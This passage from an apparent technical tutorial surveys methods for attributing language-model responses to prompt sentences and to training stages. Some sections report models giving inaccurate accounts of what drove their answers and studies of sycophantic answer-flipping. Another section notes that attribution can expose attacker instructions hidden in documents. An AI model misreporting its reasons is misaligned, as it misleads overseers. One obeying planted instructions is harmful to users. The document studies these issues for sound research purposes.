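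Let $v_j$ be a list of ones and zeros recording which of the $d$ sentences were present in ablation $j$, and let $g(v_j)$ be the logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, of the response's probability $p$. Logits can take any value, which suits a linear model better than probabilities between 0 and 1. In one common form, the fit chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g(v_j) - b - w \cdot v_j\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|.$$

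The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of sentence $i$. The second term, which makes this LASSO regression, penalizes nonzero weights and pushes most of them to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If $k$ sentences matter, the number of ablations needed grows roughly as $k \log d$, so doubling a document from 98 to 196 sentences increases it by only about 15%. In one of the researchers' examples, 32 ablations were enough for a document of 98 sentences, and the same 32 can be reused for every statement in the response.

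In the legal example, a linear fit to all four rates (leaving out the penalty and using percentages instead of logits) gives each sentence a weight of 27 points, which is also its Shapley value. The investigator would now notice both sentences. The fit is still poor, because a linear model can't represent that either sentence alone is enough. It predicts a rate of 18.5% with neither sentence, but the actual rate is 6%.

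More repetition makes the problem worse. If five sentences state the same fact, a random ablation has a 1 in 32 chance of removing all five, so a set of 32 ablations may contain one such case or none. With ten copies, the chance is 1 in 1,024. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a few ablations out of the fit and checking whether the scores predict their results, usually by computing the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) measured correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 for ContextCite with Llama 3 8B on three datasets of questions and news summaries. The linear model therefore often predicts well, but an investigator would still need to run the check on the response in question.

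A high score means that a sentence led the model to make a statement, even if the sentence doesn't support the statement. If the model misreads a passage, the passage should score highly, even though a search for supporting text might find nothing. ContextCite can also find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests with two kinds of hidden instruction, the planted text scored higher than any other source more than 95% of the time.

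### Cheaper methods

Thirty-two calls per response is too many for a service that handles millions of requests. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to approximate leave-one-out scores with less computation, including using a smaller model to compute them, or scoring large blocks of text first and then scoring the parts of the blocks that matter. Smaller models give less faithful scores, since they may rely on different sentences than the original model.

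Another approach uses attention weights, the numbers a model computes to decide how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. The model produces them anyway, in many separate units called attention heads. Averaging over all the heads gives good attributions for some models and poor ones for others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each head its own coefficient:

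$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to source $s$ while generating the response. They fit the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ to 32 ablations on each of 2,000 examples, which costs about 64,000 calls. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one call. Compared with 32 calls per response, the method pays for itself after about 2,000 responses, but the coefficients apply to one model and a new model needs its own.

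*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates all the leave-one-out scores with a number of calls that doesn't grow with prompt length. The method gradually fades parts of the prompt in random combinations, computes how the response's score changes, and extrapolates to the full removal of each part. To reach an error of about $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ calls, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of calls. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues also proved that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better.

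The guarantee holds only if the model is stable, meaning roughly that the higher-order terms in the extrapolation shrink quickly. The researchers found signs of this stability in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary run. Because the method estimates leave-one-out scores, it has the same trouble with repeated text as those scores do, however accurate the estimates are.

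| Method | Model calls for each response | What the scores estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One per part, plus one | Effect of removing each part alone |
| *AttriBoT* | Fewer or cheaper calls, for example on a smaller model | The same, approximately |
| ContextCite | 32 or more | Average effect across random removals |
| Learned attention coefficients | Less than half a call, after about 64,000 for training | The same, approximately |
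| Sketching | Depends on the allowed error, not on the prompt's length | Effect of removing each part alone |

### Influence through the response's own text

A prompt can also affect a statement indirectly, through something the model has already written. Suppose a document gives a man's year of birth as 1990, and the model responds that he was born in 1990 and then that he is 34 years old. The second statement depends on the document, but ContextCite may attribute almost none of it to the document. When ContextCite scores the later part of the response, it keeps the earlier part in place, so the model's input still contains "1990" after the document is removed.

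Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow these indirect paths. For every generated token or sentence, they score both the prompt and the earlier parts of the response, set negative scores to zero, and scale the rest to add up to 1. They then multiply the scores along each path and add up the products.

Suppose the statement about the man's age gets 80% of its influence from the statement about his birth, 10% from the sentence in the document that gives his birth year, and 10% from an unrelated sentence. The statement about his birth gets 90% from the birth-year sentence and 10% from the unrelated one. The birth-year sentence then has a total influence of $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.82$ on the statement about his age, and the unrelated sentence has 0.18. Counting only direct influence would make them equal. Including indirect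 influence improved the faithfulness of existing scores by up to 40%, averaged over tests. The method can't show that a sentence made a response less likely, because it discards negative scores.

The problem grows when models work as agents over many turns, with each step building on earlier messages and tool output. *Tokengeist* (2026) describes a method that finds the sources of a statement, then the sources of those sources, and so on. With ContextCite as the scoring method and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the model, this tracing raised the share of true sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%. Each use of ContextCite took 64 model calls, so tracing a long chain of steps requires many calls.

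### Read from the prompt or recalled from the weights

When a response states a fact that also appears in a passage in the prompt, the model may have taken it from the passage or recalled it from its weights. To help tell which, the investigator can ask the question two more times, once without the passage and once with the fact in the passage changed, for example to a different year.

| Answer without the passage | Answer with the changed passage | What this suggests |
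|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Follows the change | The model read the fact in the passage |
| Right | Keeps the original fact | The model can recall the fact and prefers it to the passage |
| Right | Follows the change | Either source was enough, and the passage wins when they disagree |

Changing the passage creates a conflict between the prompt and the weights that wasn't there originally, and a model may behave differently when these two sources conflict than when they agree. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid the conflict by training a classifier on cases where only one source is available. They took names from Wikipedia passages and used three kinds of prompt to check whether a model could supply each name without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so a correct completion had to come from the weights.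 If it couldn't, they left the name in, so a correct completion had to come from the prompt.

The researchers recorded the model's activations as it produced the first token of its response and trained a linear classifier on them to distinguish answers drawn from the prompt from answers drawn from the weights. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the classifier had an F1 score between 0.91 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The wording of the passages accounted for some of this, since classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68. But when the researchers paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, the classifier still classified 92% of the answers as coming from the weights. Its score fell to 0.72 when an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer word for word.

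The classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the prompt when the model could have used either source. Nobody can check this figure directly, because the true source is unknown in these cases and the classifier learned only from cases with a single source. Ablation instead tests whether removing the passage changes the answer. The researchers had selected questions that the model answered correctly without the passage, so removing it would usually leave the answer correct even if the model had read the answer from the passage. Ablation is useful to a company deciding whether to delete a document, but checking whether a model relies on the documents supplied requires knowing which source it used.

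Relying on an irrelevant passage instead of its own knowledge raised the model's error rate by up to about 70%, while relying on memory when the passage held the answer raised it by only about 30%.

Trinh and colleagues tested how attribution scores change when a model already has the information in its weights. They fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity documents and gave them questions with six passages, three from those documents and three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. They used four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to rank the passages before and after fine-tuning. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Scores based on the probability of the response also tended to fall after fine-tuning.

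Whether the changed rankings are a fault depends on the question. The researchers treat them as one because they think a passage supporting the answer should keep its score. But if we want to know what the model would have done without the passage, the score should fall once the model can recall the fact. More seriously, the scores couldn't identify which passages the model had learned from. The best method labeled 52% of passages correctly, when guessing would get 50%, and changing the cutoff between high and low scores didn't help. A low score may therefore mean that a passage was irrelevant or that the model could answer without it, and the investigator has to run the question without the passage to find out which.

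### Asking the model why

Asking the model what influenced it takes one message, but the answer is often wrong. In the jigsaw example, Zeng and colleagues asked Opus 4.7 which component would most change its answer if removed. Its answer was the instruction to give a smaller number. The model had not followed that instruction in any sample, and it was the only one of the three components whose removal changed nothing. The model's explanation was still plausible, since an explicit instruction to alter the answer looks like the most important part of the prompt.

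Other models made similar mistakes. Adding a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in 9 of 10 samples, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10. When the researchers asked whether the statement would change the answer, both models answered that it would not.

Such predictions can be poor even when their accuracy is high. If only 5% of edits change a model's answer, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a rule based only on how often each result occurs. On the resulting scale, 0 means no better than the rule and the maximum is 1. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.147 across nine kinds of question.

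Reinforcement learning on such questions improved the scores of three smaller models, but it didn't consistently give them special insight into their own behavior. When the researchers trained Qwen and Llama models to predict how often an edit would change an answer, Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama itself did. A model's account of its own reasons is therefore more useful for choosing which parts of the prompt to ablate than for showing what caused the response.

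## Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. To find out which part of training causes it and similar weaknesses, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave base models and later checkpoints the same test. Each multiple-choice question appeared in two prompts, one plain and one with a misleading cue, such as the user's remark that the answer is C. Other cues included an irrelevant fact, examples with wrong answers, and an invented earlier turn in which the assistant picked the wrong letter. A model flips if it answers the plain prompt correctly but switches to the cue's wrong answer when the cue is added.

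OLMo 2 has public checkpoints for each stage of post-training. When a cue was added to questions that each checkpoint could answer without one, the base model changed its answer on 5.3% of them and the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint on 57.7%. No later stage changed the rate as much. Only SFT separates those two checkpoints, so if the test was fair, SFT caused the increase.

The comparison doesn't show which SFT examples caused the change, whether any large set of conversations would have had the same effect, or what the same SFT would have done to a different base model. Because the result is a rate over many questions, working out what SFT contributed to a single response requires other measures.

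### Testing a base model fairly

A base model may not answer a question at all, as with the World War I request. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) asked base models to choose between options, but the models tended to write more questions instead. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities that the base models gave to each possible answer, but read the text that the fine-tuned models generated. They found stronger biases after fine-tuning, but part of the difference could come from the different scoring methods. Using answer probabilities for both versions would remove this doubt.

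Gupta and colleagues gave both versions identical prompts and recorded the probability of each answer letter, so only the weights differed. But the prompts ended with an instruction to reply with a single letter, and base models have had little or no training in following instructions. When the cue was a misleading argument, the OLMo 2 base model never flipped from the right answer to a wrong one, but it never kept the right answer either. The researchers explain that base models rarely give a usable letter after such an argument. Counting only flips would therefore have made the model look perfectly resistant.

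For the same reason, the raw flip counts make the base models look more resistant than they are, so the table divides each count by the number of pairs in which the model either flipped or kept the right answer.

| Model family | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 of 3,173 (0.3%) | 5,953 of 12,686 (47%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 of 3,987 (1.6%) | 5,222 of 16,458 (32%) |
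| Mistral 7B | 95 of 1,437 (6.6%) | 5,626 of 11,290 (50%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 of 3,707 (7.6%) | 7,146 of 11,046 (65%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 of 10,248 (54%) | 3,677 of 15,583 (24%) |

For Mistral, the number of flips differs by a factor of 59, but the rate differs by a factor of only about 7.5. Post-training still greatly raised the rate in four of the five families.

A better test gives the base model a format it can continue, such as a few solved examples. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested pretrained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help, but adding only 4,358 bits of material (about 545 bytes) brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. At such short lengths, the most effective material was usually a prompt with examples. An investigator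 who used only the bare question would have credited post-training with an ability that a short prompt can bring out. Ideally, an investigator would test both checkpoints in both formats, as in the two-by-two table for the court cases.

A second trap is that the base model may already have the behavior but show it rarely. If it appears with probability $p$ in each sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ samples is

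$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For problems with a correct answer, pass@$k$ is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. A behavior with a 1% probability per sample has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 10 samples, but only about a 5% chance of not appearing in 300. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always took the likeliest token, but solved after reinforcement learning. When the researchers sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate on a single sample was 23.5%.

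The third trap is that a "base" model may have learned from assistants. Qwen 2.5 is the only model in the table whose base version flips more often than its post-trained version. Gupta and colleagues point out that its developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it, but they couldn't test whether this explains the result. Midtraining can also include instructions, as in the Olmo 3 recipe, so a checkpoint from before midtraining is a better baseline where one exists.

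The result of fine-tuning also depends on the random seed, which sets, among other things, the order in which the model sees its examples. In a 2025 experiment on cognitive biases, three copies of OLMo-7B fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, on a scale from −1 to 1. Someone who had trained only the third copy would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

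### Cross-tuning

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran that experiment in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to find out whether a fine-tuned model's biases depend more on its base model or on the instruction data used for SFT. Their method, cross-tuning, has four steps.

1. Choose two base models with public instruction data whose fine-tuned versions have different biases. The researchers chose OLMo-7B, which goes with a dataset of conversations called Tulu-2, and T5-11B, which goes with Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks.
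2. Fine-tune each base model on both datasets. With three seeds for each combination, this gives 12 models.
3. Measure the same biases in every model and write each model's scores as a list, or vector.
4. Group the vectors by base model, then by instruction data, and see which grouping puts similar vectors together.

The study covered 32 biases. For each, the researchers compared responses to a neutral prompt with responses to one containing something that biases people. In the anchoring test, for example, both prompts ask a manager what share of some equipment to allocate, but one first asks whether the share will be more than 74%. A positive score means the model shifted in the direction people usually do.

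One measure of a grouping is the silhouette score. If $a$ is a model's average distance from the others in its group and $b$ its average distance from the other group, its score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. Grouping by base model gave an average of 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Using bias scores for individual scenarios instead of one average per bias gave 0.066, 0.034 and 0.006. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without information about their origins reproduced the split by base model, with two exceptions.

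The base model therefore mattered more, but 0.104 is still a low score and the groups overlap a lot. Individual biases also differ, as these averages over three seeds show.

| Base model and instruction data | Belief bias | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo with Tulu-2 | −0.20 | 0.19 |
| OLMo with Flan | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| T5 with Tulu-2 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| T5 with Flan | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Belief bias, the tendency to accept a valid argument more readily when its conclusion is believable, varies with the base model and hardly changes when the instruction data is swapped. Loss aversion instead varies with the instruction data. With 32 biases and only three seeds, one such exception could be chance, but we can't infer the origin of any particular bias from the study's overall result.

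The base models, OLMo and T5, differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, so the experiment can't show that the corpus alone caused the difference. To save computing time, the researchers also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. However, they found the same pattern in six fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other groups had made. These two base models are much more alike than OLMo and T5, which makes architecture a less likely explanation.

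### How sycophancy can come from fine-tuning when other biases follow the base model

Gupta and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that alignment tuning (their term for post-training) largely shapes sycophancy and related biases. They also checked whether the base models had a tendency to follow cues that wasn't visible in their answers. To do this, they sorted the cued prompts by whether the post-trained model had flipped or resisted, then recorded the base model's activations on the same prompts. They took the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction and tested whether it could separate flipped from resisted prompts in a held-out dataset.

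The researchers used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen resisted one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Because the post-trained model may flip mainly on harder questions, they repeated the test without the cues and subtracted that result from the original. The reported figures are averages over four model families, excluding Qwen.

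| Cue | Post-trained, with cue | Base, with cue | Base, without cue | Gap in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 | +0.17 |
| Average of five other cues | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 | +0.03 |

(The gaps are differences between unrounded figures.) Only the user's suggestion, the one cue that resembles an instruction, left a clear trace in the base models. The test checks for a single direction at the last token of the prompt, so it could miss a tendency that the model represents in some other way.

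Both findings can be true because the two studies compare different things. All 12 cross-tuned models had gone through instruction tuning, so comparing them with each other can't reveal an effect that instruction tuning has on all of them. Gupta and colleagues compared models with and without post-training, which does reveal that effect.

Before fine-tuning, OLMo had a belief bias score of 0.04 and T5 had a score of −0.03, neither significantly different from zero. Afterward, OLMo scored about −0.2 and T5 about 0.1, whichever fine-tuning dataset the researchers used. The bias appeared only after fine-tuning, and its direction depended on the base model, so it came from an interaction between the two. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out, but they assumed the latent bias and didn't measure it. The studies also tested different behaviors,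 so we would need to run the sycophancy test on cross-tuned models to know whether the base model matters as much for sycophancy.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Whether fine-tuning mostly brings out what pretraining taught is an older dispute. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. (Researchers later made a related proposal about an assistant's character, the persona selection model.)

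"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposes that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human raters judged its responses to be as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the best model available, in 43% of comparisons. The figure was 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had much more post-training. This shows that a little data can teach a model to write responses people like. It is weaker evidence about capabilities, since raters' preferences depend partly on style.

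Later studies tested capabilities more directly. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared training on the LIMA examples with training on 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as math, and the task examples led to much better scores on that task. According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), the 2024 study also found that style stops improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defined superficial knowledge as what a model can gain when only its final output layer changes. Changing that layer made responses safer and less toxic but left a gap in math and truthfulness.

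Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that these disagreements arise because nobody had defined "superficial". They define the complexity of a task $T$ for a model with weights $\theta$ as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

the length of the shortest program $P$ that uses the model to reach a score of $\delta$. The program must contain any prompt, training examples or added weights it needs, but the model itself is free. The hypothesis then says that pretraining makes short programs sufficient for many otherwise complex tasks.

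On GSM8K, the best program for a randomly initialized Olmo 3 7B scored 1.1%. The best program for the pretrained model scored 67.6% but was about 625 kilobytes long. After post-training, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes barely helped. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. But post-training also raised the best score of a smaller model, SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than make the old score easier to reach. Both models' post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain some of the effect.

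This definition addresses the critics' objection by letting the required score vary. A short program can reach 70% on a task even if reaching 90% takes a long one. But the definition ignores computing time. A short program could run a long course of reinforcement learning on problems it generates itself, and anything the model learned that way would count as superficial because the program is short.

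Studies of activations also find that post-training preserves some of a model's internal representations and changes others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) located facts by copying activations from a run on a true statement (for example, that Paris is in France) into a run on a false one, and checking which copies made the model answer "true". In Llama 3.1 8B, the locations before and after post-training had correlations of at least 0.98 on seven datasets. The direction that separates true statements from false ones also stayed similar. The direction for refusing harmful requests changed, and the base model's refusal direction had little effect in the post-trained model. A developer should therefore be more cautious about drawing conclusions from the base model when explaining a refusal than when explaining a factual error.

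### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The same dispute has continued over reinforcement learning (RL) with automatically checked answers. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions if both get many attempts at each problem. This suggested that RL makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find. The 29 problems that Qwen's base model solved within 64 samples fit this view. In the same study, much of the early gain from RL came from better formatting. But 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy under lenient grading from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the researchers count as a modest real gain in reasoning.

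Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in a response the gain from RL arises. On 120 problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, RL raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the responses, but used the RL model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model does, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

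These effects overlap, so the researchers warn against treating them as separate shares of the gain. Each borrowed token also changes what the base model writes next, and the responses became almost twice as long. When the researchers used the base model's own most likely token at the same kind of position, accuracy was only 14.7%, so the RL model's choices mattered. The experiment can't show whether the base model could have learned to make those choices from a prompt.

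The clearest evidence that RL can add something comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026). They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which rules replace one string of letters with another. Because they wrote the rules and the pretraining data, they could check every step. They then used RL to train the model to reduce a long string to a single letter, rewarding it only for reaching the right letter in a valid format. Harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the 256-token limit.

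The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve problems in these groups within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step, which the pretraining data never did. Qwen3-4B showed a similar result when simplifying logic circuits. RL also produced one kind of shortcut that no example had shown and no training problem had required, and the model applied it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

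The pretrained model had already learned the individual rules and might have solved some of these problems with a higher token limit, so RL added a shorter procedure. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts it as one, arguing that RL builds complex skills from simpler ones the model already has. Sampling can't establish that an ability is wholly absent, because a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability. Even zero successes in 1,024 attempts at one problem are compatible with a success rate of about 0.3%.

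Experiments with chess suggest that what RL does depends on the difficulty of the problem. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. A move with a probability just below 5% would still appear at least once in 64 samples about 96% of the time, so some of these discoveries may be rare behaviors that became common. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), similarly describes RL as sharpening what the base model can already do and possibly adding new behaviors near the limits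 of its ability.

Pretraining also limits what RL can add. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, models that predicted human games better after pretraining also solved more puzzles after RL. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), general-purpose models stopped improving at chess during RL, even after they had learned from 1,000 examples of a stronger model's reasoning. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too little chess in pretraining.

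Even when an ability first appears at the RL checkpoint, it may depend on how the pretraining data was arranged. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested this directly by pretraining models on two versions of the data. String-shortening steps were about equally common in both, but they tended to follow one another in the first version and were more scattered in the second. RL produced far more combined steps in the model pretrained on the first version.

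## Estimating what fine-tuning contributed to one response

Comparing checkpoints gives rates over many questions, but an investigator often has a single response to explain. With the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned model, the simplest measure is how much fine-tuning raised the log-probability of that response:

$$\log P_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x).$$

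Suppose a refusal has a log-probability of −30 under the fine-tuned model and −52 under the base model, so fine-tuning raised it by 22. Both figures are sums over tokens, so the investigator can see which tokens account for the increase. If the words "I'm sorry, but" account for 18 of the 22, fine-tuning mainly made the model more likely to start refusing and had much less effect on how it continued.

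This difference doesn't show how fine-tuning changed the model's computation or which stage of training made the change. Researchers have proposed three measures that provide more information.

| Measure | What it estimates | What it needs | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning Contribution (TuCo) | The size of fine-tuning's additions to the model's internal state | Weights of both models | 13 billion parameters |
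| Four-cell test | Whether changes in the late layers depend on changes in the early layers | Weights of both models, which must have the same architecture | 32 billion parameters |
| AA-Score | How the response's log-probability would differ without one stage of training | Gradients, optimizer states and settings recorded during training | 410 million parameters |

### The residual stream

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 of them. The model represents the token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer reads the vector and adds its own output to it:

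$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l).$$

These successive vectors make up the residual stream. Through attention, a layer can also draw on the vectors of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last token to compute the scores that determine the next token's probabilities. Each layer only adds to the vector, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers. This lets researchers split it into parts.

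### Tuning Contribution

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, split the final vector into a part from the base model's layers and a part from fine-tuning. They run the fine-tuned model on a prompt. At each layer, they also give the current vector $x_l$ to the base model's version of that layer and record what it would have added, $b_l$. The remainder $r_l$ is what the fine-tuned layer added minus $b_l$. They sum both parts over all the layers, at the last token of the prompt, and compute

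$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\lVert \sum_l r_l \rVert}{\lVert \sum_l b_l \rVert + \lVert \sum_l r_l \rVert},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the sum of the absolute values in a vector. The ratio runs from 0 to 1.

A small example, based on one in the paper, shows the calculation. A two-layer model has a vector that is a single number starting at 0. In the base model, the first layer always adds 1 and the second adds a copy of whatever it receives. In the fine-tuned model, the first layer adds 2 and the second adds nothing.

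| Layer | Input in the fine-tuned run | Base layer would add | Fine-tuned layer adds | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | | 3 | 2 | −1 |

TuCo is $1/(3+1) = 0.25$. The base model, run by itself, goes from 0 to 1 to 2, and the fine-tuned model goes from 0 to 2 and stays there. Both end at 2, so fine-tuning didn't change the next-token probabilities, even though TuCo is 25%.

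The size of the remainder can also understate the effect. If two tokens have scores of 5.00 and 4.99, a remainder that raises only the second score by 0.02 makes that token the more likely one. A much larger remainder that raises every score equally changes no probabilities.

The base part also differs from what the base model would have done by itself. In the example, the base part totals 3, but the base model run alone adds only 2. The extra 1 appears because the fine-tuned first layer passed on a larger number, which the base version of the second layer then copied. TuCo counts this interaction between the two layers as pretraining.

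Nuti and colleagues did prove that a ratio of this kind limits how far apart the two models' final vectors can be. Let $\beta$ be the largest value the ratio reaches after any layer, measured over all the tokens in the prompt. Then

$$\lVert x_L^{\text{tuned}} - x_L^{\text{base}} \rVert \le L M (1+B)^L \frac{\beta}{1-\beta},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $M$ is the largest output a base layer can produce, and $B$ is how fast that output can change with its input. If $\beta$ is 0, the final vectors are identical. Otherwise the limit is very loose. With 32 layers and $B = 1$, the factor $(1+B)^L$ is already about 4 billion. TuCo also uses the ratio after the last layer, not the largest one. Nuti and colleagues made that choice so that the shares of pretraining and fine-tuning would add up to 100%, but the guarantee applies to $\beta$.

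The first check compared excerpts of web text with conversations from a dataset made for training assistants, to see whether TuCo is higher on text that resembles the fine-tuning data. TuCo was higher on the conversations, and it separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC of at least 0.89 for eight of nine models (the ninth, Zephyr Gemma, had 0.63). It also tends to drop when a prompt is adversarial, meaning written to get around a model's safety training.

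The second check was an experiment on the remainder itself. The researchers multiplied it by a factor $\alpha$ at every layer,

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + b_l + \alpha\, r_l,$$

and varied $\alpha$ from 0.75 to 1.25. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the fine-tuned model, and at $\alpha = 0$ the layers would be those of the base model. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 1.25 increased Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects, the researchers chose the best $\alpha$ for each subject on some of the questions and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy rose significantly in 71% of the subjects, with average gains between about 1% and 3%.

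This is better causal evidence than TuCo, because the researchers changed the remainder and measured what happened. An investigator could do the same with a single prompt. When the researchers asked Llama 2 7B whether it would say that a country must have strict immigration policies, the response began with "I'm just an AI" at $\alpha = 0.75$ and with "As a responsible and ethical assistant" at 1 and 1.25. When they asked about a statement in favor of a social safety net, the response was yes at all three settings. The investigator would need several samples at each setting to rule out chance.

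TuCo can move in the opposite direction from the difference between the two models' outputs. In one test with Llama 2 7B, the prompt contained a series of questions, each followed by the answer "No", and ended with a question about whether it would rain. As the researchers added more examples, TuCo at first rose while the distance between the two models' final vectors, relative to the size of the vectors, fell. Presumably the base model was picking up the pattern and moving toward the same answer as the fine-tuned model. The researchers interpret the rise in TuCo as more fine-tuning activity inside the model, but the falling distance is a better measure of what fine-tuning did to the response.

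TuCo is cheap, at least. It takes about as much computing time as running the model twice.

### The four-cell test

The table for the court-case example combined each of two prompts with each of two versions of a model. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) makes a similar table by combining each version's early layers with each version's late layers. This tests whether the changes fine-tuning made to the late layers work by themselves or need the changes it made to the early ones.

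1. Give the base and fine-tuned models the same prompt and let each pick its likeliest token until they disagree. Call the fine-tuned model's token $t^+$ and the base model's token $t^-$.
2. Divide both models at the same layer, about 60% of the way through.
3. Run all four combinations of early layers $E$ and late layers $F$. In each, measure the margin $Y(E, F)$, which is the score of $t^+$ minus the score of $t^-$.

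These scores are also called logits. A margin of 0 means the two tokens are equally likely, and each extra logit multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. The effect of replacing the late layers is

$$\Delta_{\text{base}} = Y(E_{\text{base}}, F_{\text{tuned}}) - Y(E_{\text{base}}, F_{\text{base}})$$

after the base model's early layers, and

$$\Delta_{\text{tuned}} = Y(E_{\text{tuned}}, F_{\text{tuned}}) - Y(E_{\text{tuned}}, F_{\text{base}})$$

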